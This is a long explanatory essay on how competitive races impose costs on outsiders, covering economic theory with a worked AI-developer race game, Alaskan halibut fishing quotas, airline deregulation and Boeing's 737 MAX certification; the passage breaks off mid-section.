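# Competitive races and the costs they impose on others: from fisheries to AI development

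## How competition creates costs that the competitors do not pay

A negative externality is a cost that a person or firm imposes on others without paying for it. The usual example is a factory whose owner saves the price of a chimney filter while the smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry and damages their lungs. Competition can make such costs larger. Rivals racing for a catch of fish, a market or a military lead each gain by moving sooner, and one who slows down to spare outsiders may only let another rival win. Fishing fleets, aircraft makers, nuclear powers and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have all faced this pressure. Some of these contests have benefited the public and others have harmed it. Telling them apart requires a few ideas, most of them decades old, from economics and game theory.

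In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou described the basic case, in which a seller serves a paying customer and in doing so harms third parties who cannot make the seller pay for it. He cited a 1918 estimate of the cost of smoke. An advisory board in Manchester, a smoky town, had compared the washing costs of 100 working-class households there with those of 100 in Harrogate, a clean one. The Manchester households spent 7½ old pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. Across a city of three-quarters of a million people, that came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting the extra labour. This cost did not appear in any mill owner's accounts. To internalise a cost is to make whoever causes it bear it, through a tax, legal liability, a property right, a rule or an agreement.

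### Damage, and losses that only pass through prices

A competitor can ruin its rivals without imposing a net cost on society. When the railways came, canal owners lost their traffic, and some writers of Pigou's day wanted newcomers to count such losses as a social cost. Pigou called this a "specious fallacy". Suppose an old plant makes a unit for 7 and sells it for 10. A newcomer with better machines can take the sale only by pushing the price down to 7. The old owner loses 3 and the buyer saves 3, so society's net gain is whatever the newcomer saves in production. Economists now call the old owner's loss a pecuniary externality because it works only through prices. Smoke is different because it destroys something and gives nobody a matching gain. British regulators made a similar distinction in 1910, when the Board of Trade approved electric lighting for the Scottish town of Ardrossan without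 its council's consent. The Board held that competition with a gas supplier was no ground for objection.

The usual case for competition is that buyers gain what the losing firms lose. A firm wins customers with something better or cheaper, and its rivals have to match it. For this to work out well for everyone, the buyers and sellers have to be the only people affected. If a mill can cut its costs by burning dirtier coal, competition rewards that saving just as it rewards a better loom. Some of the saving reaches buyers as cheaper cloth, and the mill's cleaner rivals come under pressure to burn the same coal. The soot dirties the washing of neighbours who have no part in these sales, and the price of the cloth does not include that cost.

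The offset can also fail inside the market, when a firm takes customers from its rivals and the customers are no better off. Pigou gave the example of two rivals who spend equally on advertising to win each other's customers. Neither gains an advantage, and both lose the money they spent. He compared this to national spending on armaments. He also cited a complaint, in a memorandum to a 1908 railway conference, that the officers of competing lines spent much of their time scheming to win traffic when they could have been running the railway more cheaply.

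The modern term for this is business stealing: the part of a competitor's gain that is only a transfer from its rivals. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out what it does to the number of firms in a market where each must pay a set-up cost to get in. When one more firm joins N others, the total gain to buyers and sellers changes by

W′(N) = π(N) + N · (P − c′) · dq/dN

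Here π is the newcomer's profit, P the price, c′ the cost of making one more unit and q the output of each firm. If the newcomer makes the others sell less, dq/dN is negative, so the second term is a loss as long as the price is above c′. The newcomer considers only π, so it sometimes enters when society would be better off if it stayed out. In one of the paper's examples, with a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. Having seven firms instead of three loses only about 8 percent of the gains the market could yield. An entry tax, such as a licence fee, would recover some of this loss.

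Business stealing does not always make entry excessive. Its effect on welfare disappears when price equals marginal cost, and a newcomer that adds variety gives buyers a benefit it cannot fully charge for. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts to measure the effect, used data on stations, listening and advertising prices in 135 American metropolitan markets. Whether entry is excessive in radio depends largely on whether another station attracts new listeners or takes them from existing stations.

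### A race between two developers

Races usually involve both business stealing and real damage. A small game with invented numbers separates the two, and formal models of AI races build on a similar structure.

Two developers are working on rival versions of the same product. Each starts with 10 and chooses, without knowing what the other will do, whether to go slowly and carefully or to go fast. A fast developer takes 6 from a slow rival. If both go fast, neither takes anything from the other. Each developer that goes fast also causes damage of 8, with 2 falling on itself, 2 on its rival and 4 on outsiders.

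If both go slowly, each keeps 10. If only one goes fast, it ends with 10 + 6 − 2 = 14, and the slow rival ends with 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. If both go fast, each loses 2 from its own speed and 2 from the other's, leaving 10 − 2 − 2 = 6.

| | First developer | Second developer | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| First fast, second slow | 14 | 2 | −4 | 12 |
| Both fast | 6 | 6 | −8 | 4 |

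If its rival goes slowly, a developer gets 14 by going fast and 10 by going slowly. If the rival goes fast, the developer gets 6 by going fast and 2 by going slowly. Going fast is better by 4 either way, so both go fast and each gets 6, when each could have had 10 if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which means a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Exchanging promises would not help, because a developer who fully believes the rival's promise to go slowly does best by breaking its own.

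A developer that goes fast does 2 units of damage to its rival and 4 to outsiders. A tax equal to this total of 6 can help. It reduces the fast developer's payoff to 14 − 6 = 8 against a slow rival and 6 − 6 = 0 against a fast one. A slow developer still gets 10 against a slow rival and 2 against a fast one, so both developers go slowly and neither pays the tax.

### When both rivals would rather race

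So far, both developers would have preferred to slow down together. That changes if going fast also gives a developer a real benefit of 5, on top of anything it takes from its rival, perhaps because the product starts earning a year sooner. Going fast now yields 19 against a slow rival and 11 against a fast one. Both developers are better off if both race, at 11 each, than if both hold back, at 10 each, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders still lose 8. The combined total is 22 − 8 = 14, compared with 20 if both had held back, because each decision to go fast creates 5 and destroys 8.

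Two developers who negotiated in this situation would agree to race. An agreement between competitors protects outsiders only when the race harms the competitors enough that they want to end it, and this race does not harm the two developers that much.

The tax of 6 also fails. Going fast now improves a developer's position by 9: the benefit of 5, plus the 6 of business it takes from its rival (or stops the rival from taking), minus 2 of damage to itself. The developer will therefore pay the tax and still go fast. The tax covers the damage to others, which is 2 to the rival and 4 to outsiders, but not the stolen business. Society neither gains nor loses when that 6 moves from one developer to the other, but the racing developer counts only its own side of the transfer. A charge for everything that others lose would add the 6 of stolen business to the 6 of damage, for a total of 12.

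| What one developer ends with | Rival slow: stay slow | Rival slow: go fast | Rival fast: stay slow | Rival fast: go fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed has no benefit, no tax | 10 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Speed has no benefit, tax of 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed is worth 5, no tax | 10 | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| Speed is worth 5, tax of 6 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Speed is worth 5, charge of 12 | 10 | 7 | 2 | −1 |

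With a charge of 12, a developer does better by 3 if it shows restraint, whatever its rival does. That 3 equals the net harm that going fast does to the world (8 of damage minus 5 of benefit). Developers would still go fast if the benefit of speed exceeded the damage. If speed were worth 9 to its user, for example, a developer would gain 13 before the charge, so it would go fast and pay the 12, and society would be better off by 1.

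A tax too small to end a race by itself can still give the racers a reason to agree to end it. In the second game, the tax of 6 stops neither developer from racing. But if both race and pay it, each keeps only 5, which is less than the 10 each would have under mutual restraint. They are back in a prisoner's dilemma, so both would gain from an agreement not to race.

The charge of 12 is correct here because nobody except the racer gains from the rival's loss. If the same loss had brought buyers 6 in lower prices, that gain would cancel the loss, as with the canals, and the correct charge would again be 6. A regulator who wants to charge for business stealing has to know how much of a leader's success is new value and how much is business taken from other firms. Overestimating the amount taken would mean taxing ordinary good competition.

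### The standard remedies and their limits

Pigou's remedy for harm to third parties was a tax on the activity that causes it. The government doesn't need to know a firm's costs to set this tax, because a firm that faces the right charge works out for itself whether to cut back. But the government does need to know how much harm the activity causes. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) argued that this is generally unknown, because too many people feel the effects and much of the damage, such as damage to health, has no obvious price. Even a perfect measurement of today's damage would give the wrong tax. If a factory now does 50 cents of harm per unit, but would do 20 cents after installing sensible smoke controls, the right tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut output too far.

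Their cruder substitute was for the authority to pick a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and raise a charge on waste until the river meets it. Each polluter cuts back until a further cut would cost more than the charge, so the cuts happen where they are cheapest. In one case they cite, reaching a given water quality this way cost about half as much as under direct controls. They would use the method only where the existing harm is plainly large, because the standard is partly a guess. The method also relies on the authority raising the charge if the river stays dirty. Where the harm may come only once, and all at once, the authority has no earlier measurements on which to base such a correction.

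In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to treating one party as the culprit and taxing it, because protecting the victim harms the other party. If cattle stray onto a neighbour's field, the choice is between meat and crops. In his example, a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. He keeps the same number of cattle either way, and the law affects only who ends up richer. This holds as long as bargaining costs nothing and each party's rights are clear from the start.

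Coase thought bargaining had costs in practice. When smoke affects a vast number of people, he thought government regulation might well work better, but he insisted that regulation also has costs and that doing nothing is sometimes the best choice. Baumol and Oates thought voluntary bargains were typically possible only in small groups, and could hardly imagine all the inhabitants of a city negotiating one over its smog.

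Such a bargain is hard to arrange in the second game. Racing earns the two developers only 2 more in total than restraint (22 against 20), and it leaves outsiders 8 worse off. If the outsiders paid the pair 5 to hold back, everyone would be better off. But the deal has to bind both developers at once, because a developer that slows down alone gives up 9, and its restraint is worth only 4 to the outsiders. The outsiders would also have to find each other and raise the money first.

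Liability instead makes the injurer pay after the harm has happened, when a court can measure it. But injurers cannot pay more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability of $100,000 as if it brought liability of $30,000. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and L the loss if it happens. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x) · L. A risk-neutral firm whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x) · y, so it takes too little care and may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If the chance of a $5 billion accident were one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $5 million,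 but the utility would count only $100,000 of it.

Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing at all and so has a sharp reason to take it. He went through the possible repairs and found something wrong with each:

- Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums. But if the insurer cannot observe how well the utility trains its operators, a fully insured utility has less reason to train them than an uninsured one.
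- A minimum-assets rule shuts out firms that could have paid for the harm they were likely to do, though not for the worst case.
- Safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and a firm that complies with it pays nothing for the risk that remains.

Racing adds a further gap in liability, because courts do not normally award a company damages when a competitor lawfully takes its customers. Even a developer rich enough to compensate everyone it damaged would therefore owe only 6 in the second game, which was too little.

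### Groups that restrain themselves

That leaves voluntary agreement, either among the racers or among the people they harm. Both face a collective action problem: each member of a group does better by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed. The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument in 1965. In an industry of several hundred firms that would all profit from a tariff, a firm that pays towards the lobbying bears the full cost of its contribution but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. If the others succeed without it, the firm enjoys the tariff anyway. So every firm free rides, even when all of them are convinced that the tariff is in their interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

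The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives two conditions, either of which can be enough for a group to overcome the problem. The first is that the group is small. With two equal firms, each keeps half of what its own lobbying brings in, so lobbying pays if it returns more than twice its cost; with a hundred firms, it would have to return more than a hundred times its cost. The second is selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done its share. Group size matters a good deal for who ends up protected in a race. Two developers can easily strike a deal, and in the second game the deal they want is to keep racing. The loss of 8 is spread across many people, each of whom may lose too little to organise over.

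Olson's logic does not always hold. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, and found communities that had managed a shared resource for generations without state control or private ownership. In the successful communities, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and the users had a say in changing them. Monitors who answered to the users watched what people took, penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders, and there was an inexpensive way to settle disputes. Governments let the users run things themselves, and large systems were built up in layers from small ones. But these users depended on the resource they were protecting. Herders who ruin their pasture, for example, go hungry themselves. Where most of the damage falls on outsiders, as in the two-developer game, a group could meet every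 one of Ostrom's conditions and still have no reason to hold back.

Monitoring is most valuable when rivals would keep to an agreement if they could be sure of each other. The first game, where speed has no benefit of its own, becomes such a case with one change. Suppose a developer who pulls ahead gains only 1 of the 6 that the slow rival loses, because the other customers are put off and leave the market. Speed against a slow rival then yields 10 + 1 − 2 = 9, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. The other payoffs are still 6 each if both race and 2 for a slow developer with a fast rival. This is a stag hunt, a game in which restraint is the best reply to restraint (10 against 9) and racing is the best reply to racing (6 against 2). The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a hare.

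A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint yields 10q + 2(1 − q) on average and racing yields 9q + 6(1 − q). Restraint is better only when q is above 0.8. A developer that is 75 percent sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though both prefer mutual restraint. Inspections that raise its confidence to 90 percent would lead it to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would achieve nothing by themselves, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Analysts disagree about which of the two games better describes the United States and China in AI.

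## The race to catch Alaskan halibut and the quotas that ended it

Pacific halibut are large flatfish that live near the seabed, where crews off Alaska catch them on long lines of baited hooks. In the early 1990s a joint US–Canadian commission limited how many pounds the fleet could land each year, but nobody divided that total among the boats. Managers opened the season to everyone and closed it when they expected the fleet had reached the limit. In some areas they kept it open for only four days a year.

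### Why a limit on the catch led to a race

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 why a fishery open to all attracts too many boats. Newcomers join as long as the average boat earns enough to cover its costs. They ignore the fish they take from the others, so boats keep joining until the fishery as a whole makes no profit. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin gave the wider problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Hardin's solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and a legal limit on the total catch is one example.

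Such a limit can protect the fish, but it leaves them to whoever gets there first. Suppose ten identical boats share a catch worth $1 million, and each boat's share depends on its speed. For $30,000, an owner can buy an engine that doubles the boat's speed. (The numbers are invented.)

| What one boat earns | The other nine keep their old engines | The other nine buy fast engines |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its old engine | $100,000 | $53,000 |
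| It buys a fast engine | $152,000 | $70,000 |

Buying is better in both columns, so all ten owners buy. Together they spend $300,000 to land the same fish in half the time, and each ends up with $70,000 instead of the $100,000 each could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a nearly pure case of business stealing, because the limit fixes the number of fish, and whatever one boat adds to its catch, the others lose.

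The owners may keep spending after the first engine. Suppose they can spend any amount on speed, and each boat's share of the catch equals its share of the fleet's total spending. With N identical boats and a catch worth V, each owner spends until another dollar brings in only a dollar's worth of fish. Each boat's owner then spends V(N − 1)/N², and the whole fleet spends V(N − 1)/N. Ten boats would spend $900,000 to catch $1 million of fish, and a hundred boats would spend $990,000. As the fleet grows, its profit shrinks toward zero, as Gordon predicted.

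Managers then had to shorten the season to keep a faster fleet within the limit, which made speed even more valuable. EDF, an environmental group that promotes individual quotas, says in *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* that stricter rules in the 1980s made the race worse.

### A year's fishing in a few days

The fullest account of the race and what followed is the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016). The Council manages federal fisheries off Alaska and designed the quotas, so it was reviewing its own work.

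Before the quotas, crews laid their lines over one another's and set more gear than they could haul in before the season closed. The abandoned hooks kept catching fish, and the halibut commission estimated that lost gear killed between 0.77 and 3.27 million pounds of halibut a year from 1985 to 1994. Boats reached port at about the same time with hurriedly handled fish, and the processing plants froze most of it. Former crew members recalled barely sleeping during the openings. A captain who waited out a storm could lose much of the year's halibut income. The rush also made the catch limit hard to enforce, and from 1992 to 1994 the fleet landed an average of 48.2 million pounds a year against a limit of 47.1 million.

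Buyers got less fresh fish, but most of these costs fell on the people who were racing, so they had a reason to want the race to end. The two developers in the earlier game had no such reason once speed itself benefited them. Even so, the programme took 14 years to develop, according to DiCosimo's *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*. A major dispute was over who would get the fish. Owners of Seattle-based boats, which had the larger catch records, favoured restricting entry. Alaskan owners largely opposed it because they expected Seattle to receive much of the initial allocation.

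### How the quotas work

The Council settled on individual quotas in 1991, and they took effect in 1995 for halibut and for sablefish, a deep-water species. For halibut, the system works as follows:

1. People qualified for quota shares if they had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988, 1989 or 1990.
2. The number of shares each person received depended on their halibut landings in their best five years between 1984 and 1990.
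3. Each year the commission sets a catch limit for each area. A holder may land (shares held ÷ all shares in the area) × the area's catch limit. In one part of the Gulf of Alaska in 2016, a person with 100,000 of the 184.9 million shares could land 3,968 pounds.
4. Holders can fish at any time in a season that runs from March to November. If they slightly exceed their allowance, the excess comes off the next year's. A larger excess is a violation.
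5. Holders can sell their shares, but there are limits on how many one person can hold and on the size of boat that can use them. New buyers generally need 150 days' experience in a fishing crew.

The 1990 cut-off prevented another race. If later catches had counted toward quotas, every owner would have had a reason to fish harder while the Council was still working out the rules.

In the ten-boat example, each owner would now have the right to land $100,000 worth of fish. A fast engine would still cost $30,000, but it would bring in no extra fish, whatever the other nine did. The charge of 12 in the earlier game made a developer pay for the business it took from its rival, whereas a quota prevents a boat from taking the other boats' share at all. To earn more from its allowance, a crew has to get a better price per pound or spend less on catching the fish.

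The quotas create a new temptation to throw back smaller fish, because a crew that can land only a fixed number of pounds earns more if the fish are large and valuable. Some of the fish thrown back die. Sablefish crews have generally discarded more sablefish under the quotas than before. The Council has no comparable fleet-wide data for legal-size halibut.

### Season length, prices and safety after 1995

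The North Pacific Fishery Management Council compares the quota years with the average for 1992 to 1994.

| Halibut | 1992–94 average | Under the quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Days fished, as a share of the maximum season | 1% | 68–81% (1995–2014) |
| Share processed for the fresh market | just under 20% | 48% on average (1995–2014) |
| Killed by lost gear, pounds a year | 1.13 million | 0.04–0.38 million (1995–2015) |
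| Landings | above the catch limit | below the limit every year (1995–2015) |

Prices rose too, though the quotas explain only part of the increase. In 2010 dollars, the fleet earned about $1.80 a pound before the quotas and about $2.60 from 1995 to 2001. Herrmann and Criddle, whose market model the Council cites, estimated that the quotas raised prices by only 21 cents a pound in those seven years. By 2014 the fleet was earning about $5.70 a pound, but the catch limit had fallen by two-thirds and halibut was much scarcer.

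The quotas' safety record is mixed. Nobody in the halibut and sablefish fleet died in a fishing accident in the first three years of the quotas. Lincoln, Mode and Woodley compared the periods before and after the change, up to 2000, and found that the rates of deaths and rescue missions had fallen significantly. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health later extended the record to 2015 and found no clear trend. Fifteen people died between 2001 and 2015, and in some years the death rate was higher than before the quotas. The institute had only four years of data from before 1995, so it could not say how dangerous the race had been in the 1980s. Quotas let captains wait for better weather, but severe weather still contributed to all four fatal vessel disasters after 2000. Four more people drowned after falling overboard without a flotation device.

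### Evidence from 39 fisheries

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, who wrote the Council's review, made this point in a later paper, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*. New Coast Guard safety rules, for example, arrived at about the same time as the quotas. It is hard to see what besides the quotas could have stretched the season from days to months, but one fishery might still be a special case.

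Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested the idea on 39 US fisheries, including halibut. Catch shares are the general name for systems that assign portions of a total catch in advance. The researchers matched each fishery that adopted them with a similar one that did not, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in each. This kept them from attributing to catch shares any lengthening that happened equally in both. Combining the results from all the pairs, they found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons.

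There were exceptions. Crews that catch several species may hurry through the minor ones to leave more time for the valuable ones. The study also left out state-run fisheries and those without monthly catch data. Because it measured the pace of fishing, it supports the argument about speed more directly than any claim about safety or fairness.

### Who received the quotas, and who lost work

In an article for Sea Grant, a federal programme for coastal research, Birkenbach summarised critics' arguments that catch shares concentrate fishing rights among corporations at the expense of small-scale fishers and do nothing to protect fish stocks. The second point is largely right for halibut. Biologists have found no direct link between the quotas and the overall size of the stock, which declined from the late 1990s until about 2010. The catch limit is meant to protect the stock, and dividing that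 limit among holders only changes how they compete for it.

The Council gave the original shares free to people who had owned or leased boats, and crew members received nothing for their years of work. Some of those left out sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because the fleet was too large and partly because crew members' shares would have been hard to calculate. The Native Village of Eyak and four other Alaska Native tribes claimed much older rights to the same waters. In 2012 an appeals court rejected their claim by six votes to five, finding that they had used the waters continuously but had not shown that they could keep others out.

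The free shares have remained valuable to their original recipients, who can generally hire a skipper to catch their fish. Szymkowiak and colleagues report that hired skippers caught 13 percent of the halibut in 1995 and 46 percent in 2010. Shareholders who hire skippers typically keep 50 to 60 percent of the revenue, so someone who fished in the 1980s can collect half the value of a catch without leaving harbour. A young fisher has to buy shares to get started. The Council has since restricted the use of hired skippers for newly bought shares, and their part of the catch fell to 38 percent in 2014.

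An auction, or an allocation that included crews, would have ended the race just as well by removing the reward for speed. As in Coase's cattle example, the choice of who held the rights mainly determined who became richer, although giving them to boat owners probably made the plan easier to pass.

There were also 73 percent fewer halibut boats and 44 percent fewer shareholders in 2014 than in 1995. Defenders can reply that the race had produced too many boats and that reducing their number was one of the programme's aims. The Council's limits on trading also helped keep small boats in the fishery. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 percent of the fleet before the quotas and 35 percent on average afterwards. But Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew estimated that the trading limits reduced the value of the halibut fishery by about $117 million over the life of the programme.

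Crews have the strongest complaint. The fisheries probably lost several thousand jobs, though nobody kept a proper count. One union had 175 members working on 37 boats in 1994 and 61 on 12 boats in 2015, partly because a long season requires fewer hands than a race. Crew members who stayed generally earned more over a season, and some nearly quadrupled their income in the first year, but their percentage of each boat's revenue fell as jobs became scarce. Much of this evidence comes from a single workshop with 18 participants, held 21 years after the change. The gains to those who stayed were probably large enough to compensate those who left, but the programme included no such payment.

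### Why the halibut catch could be divided

Quotas suited the halibut fishery unusually well because one federal system could bind every boat that fished commercially for halibut off Alaska. Boats must report their landings, so officials can check each quota holder's landings against their limit. A fee of up to 3 percent of the catch's value helps pay for this monitoring. Landing records also showed who had fished in the years used to allocate the quotas.

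Quotas could end the race even in a large group. Hartley and Fina report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that halibut had more participants in 1995 than any other fishery under individual quotas. Thousands of owners could hardly have negotiated quotas among themselves, but they didn't have to, because the law also bound those who objected.

The prize was easy to split because the catch limit was millions of pounds of fish, and officials could assign every pound before the season began. They could not have split a prize that goes only to whoever finishes first.

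## Airlines and aircraft makers: competition under shared safety rules

The halibut quotas replaced a race with fixed shares, but the US government increased competition among airlines. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out those controls and left airlines to compete on price. Critics worried that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training, which passengers cannot see.

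The Act deregulated only fares and routes. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that federal safety standards stayed as strict as before. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept enforcing them, so airlines could compete on price but had to follow the same safety rules.

### Fares, traffic and accidents since 1978

The median air fare fell by almost 40 percent after inflation between 1980 and 2005, according to *Airline Deregulation*, a 2006 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Over the same period, the average number of competing airlines per route rose from 2.2 to 3.5. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites GAO figures from the 1990s showing that departures had also risen, by 50 percent at airports serving small communities and 68 percent at those serving large ones.

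Competition explains only part of the fall in fares. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 2000 that fares were 22 percent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation*, which cites their estimate in support of deregulation, puts the total fall since 1978 at 44.9 percent. On those figures, a $100 ticket fell to about $55 and would have fallen to about $71 even under regulation. Deregulation would then account for roughly a third of the drop.

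Some travellers gained little. Fares fell less on short routes and those with few passengers, and GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1996) found the largest fare increases in the Southeast and Appalachia. Econlib, an online economics library, cites a 1990 government finding that fares at the eight hubs most dominated by a few airlines were 18.7 percent higher than on similar routes elsewhere. Some employees also lost out. By 2006, only two airlines still had active defined-benefit pension plans.

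Fatal accidents became rarer even as traffic grew. The Cato Institute counted an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation and 3.8 a year after it. The rate of all accidents, including non-fatal ones, fell from about 6.5 per million departures in 1968–78 to 3.5 in 1979–89. But accident rates had already been falling for decades as aircraft and air traffic control improved, so competition probably did not cause the decline. Kanafani and Keeler found no evidence in 1990 that deregulation had slowed the improvement.

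### Why cheaper flying did not become more dangerous

When an airline's plane crashes, the airline loses customers, crew and an aircraft, whereas a mill owner loses nothing when soot lands on a stranger's washing. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) explains that a safer airline may be able to charge higher fares, pay lower insurance premiums and hire staff for lower wages. Crashes are also hard to hide, and federal investigators publish what they learn about the cause.

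Reputation alone would still be a weak safeguard, because accidents are rare. The airlines in Rose's study had 3.42 accidents per million departures in 1981–86, and about one accident in eight was fatal over the whole study. At those rates, an airline with 75,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about once in 30 years. An airline twice as dangerous would still have a better-than-even chance of going ten years without a fatal accident, so passengers could not tell the two apart by their records.

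The FAA's rules help fill that gap. Inspectors can check maintenance and training before anyone dies, and every airline must meet the same minimum standards. A careful airline therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will undercut it by skipping repairs. The FAA must also certify an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can sell it for use in the United States. Some people now propose a comparable system for AI.

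### Rose's study of profits and accidents

Rules set a minimum, but airlines still decide how much to spend above it and how carefully to comply. Rose tested whether their finances affect those decisions. She collected data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, a total of 726 yearly records, and modelled accidents as rare random events:

expected accidents = D · exp(Xβ)

Here D is an airline's departures that year, in thousands. X stands for the conditions that might affect its risk, and β for the estimated weight of each. Rose was most interested in the airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also allowed for average flight length, past experience, foreign flights, flying in Alaska, and changes over time that affected every airline.

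An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with the average accident rate for 1981–86, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both making money and avoiding accidents.

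The effect seemed strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the six largest. Her data included too few accidents to be sure of that difference, so she also looked at incidents, such as near misses, from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while higher profits at large airlines were associated with more reports. Incident data are less reliable than accident data because a conscientious airline may report more of what goes wrong.

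Rose suggested several explanations. A struggling airline may be unable to borrow for safety improvements, or may be so close to bankruptcy that it has little left to lose, like Shavell's under-insured utility. The FAA may also watch the largest airlines more closely.

Financial pressure probably reduces safety somewhat, so competition could do harm if it cuts into profits, but that harm looks small beside the long-term improvement in safety. A drop of 7.6 percentage points in profit margin would raise the accident rate by about 7 percent, whereas the rate nearly halved between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. Rose found no rise in accident risk after 1978, though she did not treat her results as a case for or against deregulation.

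Later research found a more complicated link between profits and accidents. Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and less likely when they were well above or below it. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving could get them to the target.

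### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, argue that this good safety record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

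In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. A month later the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. But in the spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

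The programme ran to a tight schedule, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining by letting existing 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

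The new engines made this promise harder to keep. Their larger size and different position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

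Boeing had early warning of the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. In 2013, staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

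In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a change that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. That August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, without a simulator, that it expected to take about two hours.

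### Certification work in the maker's hands

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, because they know the aircraft well and the agency has limited staff. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

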